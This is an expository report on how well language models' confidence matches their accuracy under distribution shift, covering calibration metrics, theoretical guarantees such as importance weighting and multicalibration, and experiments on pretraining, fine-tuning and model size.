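# Language model calibration under distribution shift and in unfamiliar domains

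## What calibration means and what counts as unfamiliar to a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so people who rely on a model would like each answer to come with a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 taken as the model's probability that the answer is correct. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

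Researchers measure calibration by asking a model questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with its accuracy. Strictly, the result applies only to those questions, but people also use the model for other subjects, in other languages, or about events that happened after its training text ended. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit or check the model's confidence (the source data) and the data on which people use the model (the target data). A model could be well calibrated on the source data and badly overconfident on the target data, meaning that its average confidence there exceeds its accuracy.

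There is little public information about language models' calibration, even without distribution shift. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

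### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the definition formally: for every confidence level p, the probability that an answer is correct, given that its confidence is p, equals p. No finite test can check every value of p. Researchers instead sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, weighted by bin size:

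ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose we sort ten of a model's answers into two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for anything higher. The model gives four answers a confidence of 0.95, and three of them are right, so accuracy in the upper bin is 0.75 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. It gives the other six a confidence of 0.40, and three are right, so accuracy in the lower bin is 0.50 and the gap is 0.10. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.14.

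Average confidence over all ten answers is 0.62 and accuracy is 0.60, so overall overconfidence is only 0.02. The model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and the two errors nearly cancel. ECE prevents this cancellation by dropping the sign of each gap, but as a result it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. For that reason, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) report overconfidence separately in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

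The Brier score does not use bins. It counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then averages the squared difference between that outcome and the model's confidence, so lower is better. The ten answers above score 0.247. A model that gave all ten a confidence of 0.60 would have an ECE of zero and a slightly better Brier score of 0.240. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes ECE toward zero, whereas the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

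Neither number isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely:

| Ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
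|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.14 | 0.247 | 0.625 |
| Confidence 0.70 on all ten; seven are right | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| Confidence 0.99 on seven right answers, 0.95 on three wrong ones | 0.278 | 0.271 | 1 |

The flat 0.70 is perfectly calibrated and gives no hint about which three answers to throw out. The model in the last row ranks its answers without a mistake, yet 0.95 is a terrible description of answers that are all wrong. A correction to the numbers could repair that model. No such correction could help the flat one, because the information is missing. (The last ECE also depends on where the bins fall. An extra bin edge at 0.97 would raise it to 0.292.)

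Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment. That claim seems too strong for a system that only has to pick out its weakest answers for a person to review, though a doctor who wants to know the actual risk of error does need calibration.

### Where the confidence number comes from

There are several ways to measure a language model's confidence in an answer. The most direct uses the probability the model assigns to each token it produces. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Some commercial models don't return usable token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could not get them from DeepSeek's models or from OpenAI's o3.

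Stated confidence needs no such access, because the user asks for a probability and the model writes one out. These numbers tend to be coarse. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the probabilities given by six ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for five reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

Answer consistency measures how strongly a model's answers to one question concentrate on a single answer. Researchers can estimate it by asking the question repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears. For multiple-choice questions, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) computes it directly as 1 − H ÷ log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the model's probabilities over them. The result ranges from 0, when the probabilities are even, to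 1, when all the probability is on one option. With four options, a model that puts 0.97 on one and 0.01 on each of the rest has a consistency of about 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right.

These signals are not interchangeable, and even a single signal can change with how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probability. The AUROC of token probability averaged 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 in both cases, so stated confidence looked better than token probability in the first case and worse in the second. Researchers who change the prompt along with the questions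 when studying distribution shift could easily mistake a measurement effect for a shift effect.

Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish confidence in one particular response from the model's chance of solving the question. If a model gets a question right on 60% of runs, a confidence of 0.6 matches its ability exactly and has a Brier score of zero when scored against that ability. Scored against single responses, the same 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24, entirely because the answers vary between runs.

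When raw confidence is off, researchers often apply recalibration, a correction fitted after training. The simplest version is temperature scaling. Before a model produces probabilities it produces a raw score zₖ for each option k, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number T:

probability of option k = exp(zₖ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

With two options scoring 3 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. Practitioners choose the T that gives the correct answers in a held-out set the highest overall probability. Changing T doesn't change the order of the options, so the model's answer stays the same. Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way on one image classifier. They also stated that the method assumes the fitting and test data come from the same distribution.

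### How the data can change

Write x for a question and y for its correct answer. Machine-learning researchers classify shifts by which probabilities move.

In covariate shift, the mix of questions changes (p(x)), but the correct answer to each question does not (p(y|x)). Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every question in a batch. Half are on history, where it is right 95% of the time, and half are on chemistry, where it is right 65% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole batch, but a chemist who asks it only chemistry questions gets 80% confidence and 65% accuracy, even though the model and the correct answers are the same.

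In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the mix of correct answers changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines it as a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed, and gives the motivating example of a disease that may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. For a comparable case, suppose someone calibrates a fact-checking language model on claims of which half are false, and the model gives one claim an 80% chance of being false. If the model then moves to a source where only one claim in ten is false, the correct probability for the same claim falls to 31% by Bayes' rule.

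In concept shift, the correct answer to the same question changes, so p(y|x) changes too. For example, the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes when a new one takes office. A change of setting can also change the correct answer. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. That paper calls this kind of change "label shift", so the term has two incompatible meanings in the literature. This report uses "label shift" as Lipton and colleagues defined it.

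Real shifts usually combine more than one kind of change. Moving from English to Swahili changes the questions, and it may also change the right answer to a question about local law.

### What "out of distribution" can mean

Researchers call target data "out of distribution" when it differs from the source data. The phrase used to be fairly clear. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designer of a test once specified both the training set and the test set. Now a developer trains a model on much of the web, usually without publishing the text, and other people write the tests. A question can be new to such a model in at least three senses.

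The strictest definition of an unfamiliar question is that nothing like it appeared in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from raw text. Outsiders can seldom establish this. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 models and found that only nine came with adequate information about the overlap between training and test data. Even open data is hard to search. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the later-stage training data of the open model Olmo 3, plus a 1% sample of its pretraining text, for items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, two programming tests. Standard filters had little effect, and the best single method removed 6.5% of the duplicates. A model that seems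 to cope with unfamiliar questions may therefore have trained on equivalent ones.

One way around the problem is to train a model on data that excludes what it will be tested on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then tests it on stories with typos. The typos are almost certainly new to the model, but nobody would use such a model in practice.

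In a weaker sense, a question is unfamiliar if it is new relative to post-training, the later stage that turns the raw text predictor into an assistant and sometimes trains it to report confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trains confidence on mathematics problems and treats three other question sets, including the trivia collection TriviaQA, as out of distribution. Trivia is foreign to that mathematics training, but the facts behind it probably appear throughout the pretraining text.

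In the weakest sense of "unfamiliar", a question differs only from the data used to fit or check the model's confidence. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), "distribution shift" includes fitting a correction on one group of languages, such as the Romance languages, and applying it to the rest.

Most studies test this last sense because it is the one outsiders can control. The 2022 review of generalisation research classified 619 experiments on language systems and found that most placed the shift between a task's training and test data. Far fewer compared pretraining data with test data, and in those cases researchers mostly assumed a shift without checking for it. If a correction works when moved from one familiar subject to another, that is weak evidence that it will work on subjects the model has read nothing about.

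### Unfamiliar and difficult

Unfamiliar material is usually also harder, and difficulty alone can worsen calibration. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right on 80% of easy history questions and 60% of hard ones. Its calibration error is 0 on the easy questions and 0.2 on the hard ones, even though neither set is unfamiliar. In a related pattern called the hard-easy effect, both people and language models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A study that finds more overconfidence when a model moves from school science to specialist medicine has therefore not shown whether unfamiliarity or difficulty caused it.

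Some designs separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Yax and colleagues put whole topics in either the training set or the test set, and chose the split so that each model's accuracy was similar on both. Lower accuracy alone therefore cannot explain worse confidence estimates on the new topics. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) varies familiarity while keeping the task the same by repeating grammatical contrasts with rarer words, although it tests which sentence a model prefers, not its confidence. Michael and colleagues varied difficulty alone. Their LifeEval test gives a person's sex and current age, then asks the model to guess the age at death and how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The task is the same each time, and official life tables supply the real probability.

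### The kinds of study

In mathematical work, researchers assume that one of the probabilities above stays fixed and derive the consequences for calibration. Experiments on pretraining and model size test different models on the same questions to isolate the model's effect. To test whether a correction transfers, researchers fit temperature scaling or a similar method on one dataset and apply it to another without changing the model. Others train the model itself to report confidence, holding out entire subjects to test how well what it learned generalizes beyond the training examples.

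Translated questions, reworded questions and degraded images allow tighter control because the correct answer stays the same and each altered item can be compared with its original. Surveys of medicine, law and expert science are closer to real use but generally do not separate novelty from difficulty. Questions about events after the training data end come nearest to guaranteed novelty for a deployed model, though they are often hard for anyone. Studies of abstention and of detecting unfamiliar inputs have a more practical purpose, which is to test whether a confidence signal is good enough to decide when a model should not answer.

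## What can be proved about calibration when the data change

As the history and chemistry example showed, a model calibrated on source data can be miscalibrated on target data, even if its accuracy on each question stays the same. This can also happen when the proportion of familiar questions changes. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every answer, and it is right on 90% of familiar questions and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If three quarters of the source questions are familiar, its accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, which matches its confidence. If only a quarter of the target questions are familiar, its accuracy is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%, and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

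Collecting more source data with the same mix would not help. A guarantee needs an assumption about how the two sets of data are related, and existing theorems differ mostly in that assumption.

### When calibration survives

Write a(x) for the model's chance of answering question x correctly. Its accuracy at confidence level s is the average of a(x) over the questions that receive that confidence:

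accuracy at s = Σₓ p(x | s) × a(x)

Under covariate shift, a(x) stays fixed and only the mix of inputs p(x | s) changes. The model stays calibrated at level s exactly when the new mix has the same average accuracy as the old one. In the example above, the average fell from 80% to 60%, so calibration failed.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for classifiers. It is much weaker than requiring the source and target data to be identical. In the paper's example, the input is a single number x, centred on −0.5 in the source data and on 0.5 in the target data. The model's confidence in one class is 1 − x²/4, and the true probability of that class is 1 − |x|/2. The confidence is 0.75 at both x = −1 and x = 1, and the true probability is 0.5 at both, so moving inputs from the left to the right doesn't change the accuracy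 at that confidence level. The model is badly overconfident there both before and after the shift. The condition preserves the accuracy at each confidence level, whether or not the model was well calibrated on the source data.

A model whose confidence matched its accuracy on every individual question would therefore stay calibrated under any covariate shift. When covariate shift does break calibration, it is because the model gives the same confidence to questions it finds easy and questions it finds hard. ECE can change even when the condition holds, because it weights each bin by its size. If a model is calibrated at 0.6 and overconfident at 0.95, its ECE will rise when it gives more of its answers at 0.95 on the target data.

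Checking the condition directly would require correct answers for the target data. Dong and colleagues avoid this by training an extra output layer on the source answers to estimate the true probabilities. For each confidence bin, they compare the average estimate on the source data with the average on unlabelled target data, then train the model to shrink the gap. In the 80% example, the gap would be 0.2 if the estimates were right. But the extra layer has learned only from source answers, so its estimates for unfamiliar questions are open to the same doubt as the confidence they are meant to check.

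### Importance weighting and its limits

If the target mix is known, it is possible to correct for it by counting some source questions more heavily than others. Let p(x) be the density of question x in the source data and q(x) its density in the target data. For any quantity L(x, y), such as the squared gap between confidence and correctness, the target average is

Σ q(x) p(y|x) L(x, y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) × [q(x) ÷ p(x)] × L(x, y)

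The right-hand side is an average over the source distribution, with each example weighted by w(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x). The derivation assumes covariate shift, meaning that p(y|x) is the same in the source and target distributions, so the method fails if the correct answers to the same inputs change.

In the 80% example a familiar question has weight 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 1/3 and an unfamiliar one has weight 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. Out of 100 source answers, the model gets 67.5 familiar and 12.5 unfamiliar questions right on average. The weighted count of right answers is 67.5 ÷ 3 + 12.5 × 3 = 60 out of a weighted total of 100, so a correction fitted on the weighted data would lower the confidence from 80% to 60%. (That is right for the target as a whole, though still wrong for either kind of question taken alone.)

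The two densities are usually unknown. In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) estimate the weights by training a second classifier to predict whether an input came from the source or target data, using equal numbers of each. If g(x) is the probability it gives to "source", then w(x) = (1 − g(x)) ÷ g(x). In the example, an unfamiliar question would have g(x) = 0.25, which again gives a weight of 3. This method needs questions from the target data but not their answers.

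The correction becomes unreliable when the target contains inputs that are rare in the source. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 source questions are unfamiliar but 90% of target questions are. Each of those ten questions gets a weight of 90, and together they make up 90% of the weighted data. An accuracy of 50% measured on ten answers has a standard error of about 16 points, so the correction is mostly noise. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this instability in finite samples as a persistent weakness of the method. Large weights also loosen Park and colleagues' error bound, which multiplies the second classifier's error by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. That factor is 256 when U is 3 and 10,000 when U is 9.

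When the target contains inputs the source never had, p(x) is zero, the weight is infinite, and there is no source example to apply it to. No method can guarantee calibration on these inputs without outside knowledge. For example, two worlds could have identical source data with nothing on Swahili land law, while the model gets 90% of questions on the subject right in one world and 10% in the other. Any correction fitted to the source gives the same average confidence on these questions in both worlds, so it is off by at least 40 percentage points in at least one of them. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves calibration guarantees for well-behaved weights, but calls the problem "hopeless" when the weights are unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved. Weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights, so it also needs the source to cover the target's inputs.

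Park and colleagues try to create overlap by learning features in which source and target inputs look alike. A similar step is unavoidable for language models because two sets of questions rarely share an exact sentence, so any useful weight has to depend on a summary of each question, such as its subject. This requires the stronger assumption that questions with the same summary have the same average accuracy in both sets. Learning features that make the two sets look alike does not guarantee that this assumption holds.

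### Calibration in several domains at once

A developer who cannot get target data may still have source data from several domains. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) study what follows if a classifier is calibrated in each domain separately. In their example, a classifier assigns some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The classifier is probably relying on a clue whose meaning differs between the hospitals. Pooling the data from both hospitals could hide this problem completely.

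A model that is calibrated in each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them, as long as the domains themselves don't change. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in every domain, they are right 80% of the time overall, whatever the proportions. Checking familiar and unfamiliar questions separately would have exposed the miscalibration in the 80% example, where accuracy at the same confidence was 90% on familiar questions and 50% on unfamiliar ones.

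Guaranteeing calibration in domains outside the mixture takes much stronger assumptions. Wald and colleagues call a feature spurious if its relation to the correct label varies between domains, as with marks that technicians make on X-rays. Their main theorem concerns linear classifiers and features that follow a normal distribution for each label. If the classifier is calibrated in more than 2d domains, where d is the number of spurious features, and those domains differ in a sufficiently general way, then it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is then calibrated in every new domain where only those features change, even if their relation to the label reverses. Unlike importance weighting, this allows p(y|x) to change, but only through the spurious features. The theorem also assumes that the domain does not affect the label directly and that there are no hidden causes.

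With ten spurious features, the theorem would require at least 21 domains, and it assumes a linear model, which a language model is not. Wald and colleagues treat it more as motivation than as justification for their practical methods. Using these methods to train for calibration across hospitals raised a standard tumour classifier's accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%, but this does not establish that its confidence was calibrated there. A related recalibration method, multi-domain temperature scaling, predicts a temperature for each new domain. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, consider it impractical because the domains used for fitting must already capture the shift that the model will later face.

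### Multicalibration and unseen populations

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, start from a single source and prepare for many possible targets in advance. They use multicalibration, a fairness idea that asks predictions to be unbiased within many overlapping groups as well as overall. In the version they need, a predictor f passes if, for every function c in a chosen collection,

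|average over source of c(X) × (Y − f(X))| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. For a language model, Y would be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f would be the confidence.

The test applies to distribution shift when c is an importance weight. The weighted source average of Y − f(X) equals its plain average over the target, so a predictor that passes the test for that weight has an average prediction within α of the target's true average. A predictor that passes for a thousand weight functions has this guarantee on all thousand corresponding targets, and its developer needs no data from them. The flat confidence of 0.8 fails when the weight is 1/3 on familiar questions and 3 on unfamiliar ones. The weighted average is then −0.2, which matches its overconfidence of 0.2 on the target. Confidences of 0.9 on familiar questions and 0.5 on unfamiliar ones pass for every weight that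 depends only on familiarity.

The theorem covers covariate shifts whose weights lie in the chosen collection. For other shifts, it adds an error term that grows as the true weights move away from that collection. It is therefore not useful for inputs absent from the source. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole target, so a predictor could satisfy it while being overconfident at one confidence level and underconfident at another. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the result with conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over to the target.

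To test the idea, Kim and colleagues used one US health survey to predict the 15-year death rate in another with a different mix of participants. The rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target, so reusing the source average gave an error of 10.1 points. Importance weighting cut the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary predictor trained on the source cut it to 1.1, and a multicalibrated one cut it to 0.5. Multicalibration reduced the ordinary predictor's error from 6.0 points to 1.8 for people aged 18 to 24, but increased it from 0.5 to 2.2 for those aged 75 and over. In a separate simulation with extreme shifts, a predictor multicalibrated with decision trees did well when a decision tree had generated the shift and poorly when a logistic formula had. Performance therefore depends heavily on the choice of collection, which has to be made before anyone knows the target.

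### Facts that are rare in training

Even without distribution shift, a calibrated model must make errors about some unfamiliar facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, that no rule could predict from other facts. Their model learns from n independent documents, each with at most one such fact and no falsehoods, and then generates text without a prompt. They assume that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones and that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

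"Calibrated" has a different meaning here. It describes how often the model produces a statement, not its confidence in an answer. Statements that the model generates with probability z must on average appear with probability z in the language it learned from. With 99% probability, the rate of plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, then satisfies

hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen exactly once ÷ n) − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

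The bound depends on the count of facts seen once because of the Good–Turing estimate. In a sample, the share of items that appear once is close to the probability that the next item will be new. If half the lunch reports in a sample appear once, about half of future reports will be new. A calibrated model must produce new reports at about that rate, but it cannot separate true ones from false ones, and nearly all possible new reports are false. With a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, the lower bound on a perfectly calibrated model's rate of false reports is about 49%. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose rate does not exceed the share of facts seen once, so the bound cannot be made much stronger in general.

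The theorem does not make overconfidence inevitable. A model with no information about someone's birthday can give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Any date it produces will almost certainly be wrong, but a confidence of 1/365 in that date is exactly right. The date misleads readers only when it is shown without that confidence.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to models that take prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear once in pretraining, they expect a model to err on at least 20% of birthday questions after pretraining. These errors are not inevitable, because a system that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it gives up calibration in the generative sense. They treat distribution shift as a separate source of error, which could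 add to this one.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under the same assumptions about sparse and unpredictable facts, any model that puts substantial probability on statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Even a model that gives up calibration therefore has to stop producing unseen statements of this kind to avoid hallucinating. This conclusion does not extend to arithmetic or other matters where a rule can separate new truths from new falsehoods.

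### Inputs far from the training data

Some networks become more confident as inputs move further from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies a linear formula in each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region and stays there. Under a mild condition on the formulas, the gap between the top score and the others then grows in proportion to the multiplier, so confidence approaches 1 for almost any starting input.

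Temperature scaling only postpones this. If the gap between two classes' scores is half the multiplier, a multiplier of 10 gives a gap of 5 and a confidence of 0.993. A temperature of 2 lowers that to 0.924, but doubling the multiplier brings it back to 0.993. The result also depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues prove that networks based on distance to stored examples give all classes almost equal probability far from the training data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class can prevent arbitrarily high confidence.

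The proof needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply even to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It applies even less to text, because a user picks tokens from a fixed vocabulary, the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, and the length of the input is limited. Language models also contain attention layers, which multiply together quantities computed from the input, so the models do not reduce to a linear formula in each region. Most also have normalization layers, which rescale the model's internal numbers and stop the output scores from growing indefinitely. A language model may still be very confident about strange text, but this theorem does not imply that it will be.

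## Experiments on pretraining and model size

The theorems above rest on assumptions that nobody can check for a deployed language model, so many researchers measure calibration before and after a shift to see which models stay well calibrated. Broad pretraining might help by leaving few subjects unfamiliar. Larger models learn more from their training text and might also learn more about when they are likely to be wrong.

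In the usual experiment, researchers fit several models on one dataset. They measure each model's accuracy and ECE on held-out questions from that dataset, then on a second dataset with the same task but different material. They consider a model more robust than another if its ECE rises less.

### Calibration as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers on two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on images damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased, whichever method produced the confidence. The table gives ECE across the 80 damaged versions of each test set.

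| Source of confidence | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, uncorrected | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| One network with temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Average of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling worked well on mild damage and much less well on severe damage. On a third dataset, of clicks on online adverts, it made calibration under shift slightly worse than no correction. The best method overall was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starting points. An ensemble has more computing capacity than a single network, so Ovadia and colleagues also tested single networks with twice as many filters per layer. These were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium to heavy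 damage, so extra size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage.

### Pretraining

None of those networks had the broad pretraining of a language model. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared two early pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with older models that started from pretrained word vectors but otherwise learned only from the task's examples. The table includes ESIM, the stronger of the older models. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, then MNLI), whether two sentences mean the same thing (Quora questions, then tweets), and which of four endings best continues a passage (SWAG, then HellaSWAG). Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

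| Test data | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | 88.3%, 1.3% | 90.0%, 2.5% | 91.2%, 1.9% |
| MNLI (target) | 60.9%, 12.8% | 73.5%, 7.0% | 78.8%, 3.6% |
| Quora (source) | 87.8%, 3.7% | 90.3%, 2.7% | 91.1%, 2.3% |
| Tweets (target) | 84.0%, 8.4% | 87.6%, 8.5% | 86.7%, 9.6% |
| SWAG (source) | 52.1%, 7.0% | 79.4%, 2.5% | 82.5%, 1.8% |
| HellaSWAG (target) | 32.1%, 19.6% | 34.5%, 12.6% | 41.7%, 11.9% |

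On MNLI, RoBERTa was far better calibrated than ESIM, but it was also 18 points more accurate, which could account for the whole difference. On tweets, the pretrained models were more accurate than ESIM but no better calibrated. The clearest evidence for pretraining comes from HellaSWAG, where BERT was only 2.4 points more accurate than ESIM but had an ECE 7 points lower. BERT's confidence must therefore have been better suited to a test that both models mostly failed. Even this comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, because BERT also has a different architecture and 110 million parameters, compared with ESIM's 4 million.

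Theory gives some reason to expect pretraining to improve calibration. Pretraining normally uses cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the token that comes next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) derives conditions under which this loss also makes a model calibrated over the meanings of whole answers. The derivation covers questions drawn from the model's training distribution, so it does not guarantee calibration on unfamiliar ones. It also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, and it predicts that reasoning in text before answering can break calibration.

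### Fine-tuning and rising confidence

Researchers usually turn a pretrained model into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples of one task. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) finds that RoBERTa is well calibrated on its original task of filling in missing words, and argues that ordinary fine-tuning erases some of the features that made it well calibrated.

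*A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) tracked how confidence changed as RoBERTa and T5, another early model, were fine-tuned. At first, accuracy and confidence both rose but at different speeds, so ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Then accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising for both right and wrong answers.

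T5 was severely overconfident on new data. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it answered 86.5% of MNLI questions correctly, with an average confidence of 94.9%. On ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool models, its accuracy fell to 31.3%, but its average confidence was still 85.6%. Its confidence on ANLI was slightly higher for wrong answers (86.4%) than for right ones (83.8%), so it did not help tell them apart.

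Chen and colleagues also found that calibration could improve under shift when the source dataset was the harder one and the model did better on the target. Studies that always move from easy data to hard data would miss this.

Fine-tuning still has this effect on much larger models. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions. They tested it on the harder ARC-Challenge, on the science questions of SciQ, and on CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. In separate runs, they fine-tuned the same model directly on ARC-Challenge and SciQ, which shows how well calibrated it would have been without the shift.

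| Test data | Accuracy after ARC-Easy | ECE after ARC-Easy | ECE after fine-tuning on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4% | not reported |

ECE nearly tripled between ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, a rise of 12 points. Most of the rise came from harder questions. The model trained on ARC-Challenge itself did almost as badly, so the change of training data accounted for only about 1 point. If all the error is overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which was between 97% and 99% on all four datasets. With confidence that high throughout, ECE mostly reflected how often the model was wrong.

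Xie and colleagues found that ECE was lowest early in fine-tuning, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. They therefore save the model at that early point and restart fine-tuning with penalties for moving away from the saved version's predictions and from the uncertainty implied by how it groups examples internally. This cut ECE on CommonsenseQA from 25.4% to 12.5% with about the same accuracy. With the new method, ECE on ARC-Challenge was 9.3% after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, compared with 3.6% after fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge itself. The shift now accounted for more than half of the error, an effect that the original model's overconfidence had almost hidden.

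### Larger and newer models

In early work on model size, Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider image networks tended to be worse calibrated. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) reports that Dan and Roth (2021) also found smaller pretrained language models to be more reliable.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion from 180 image models in 16 families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photos, but in most families they were better calibrated under shift. Accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated on the shifted data, so the larger models' advantage may simply reflect their accuracy. More pretraining data had no consistent effect. Increasing one model's pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images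 raised its accuracy, but its ECE on ordinary photos after temperature scaling stayed at 1.85%.

Minderer and colleagues also found that ECE can be misleading in such comparisons. When a bin contains few answers, random variation creates an apparent gap between confidence and accuracy, and the size of this bias depends on the model's accuracy. In one set of models, whether the more accurate models had higher or lower ECE depended only on the number of bins.

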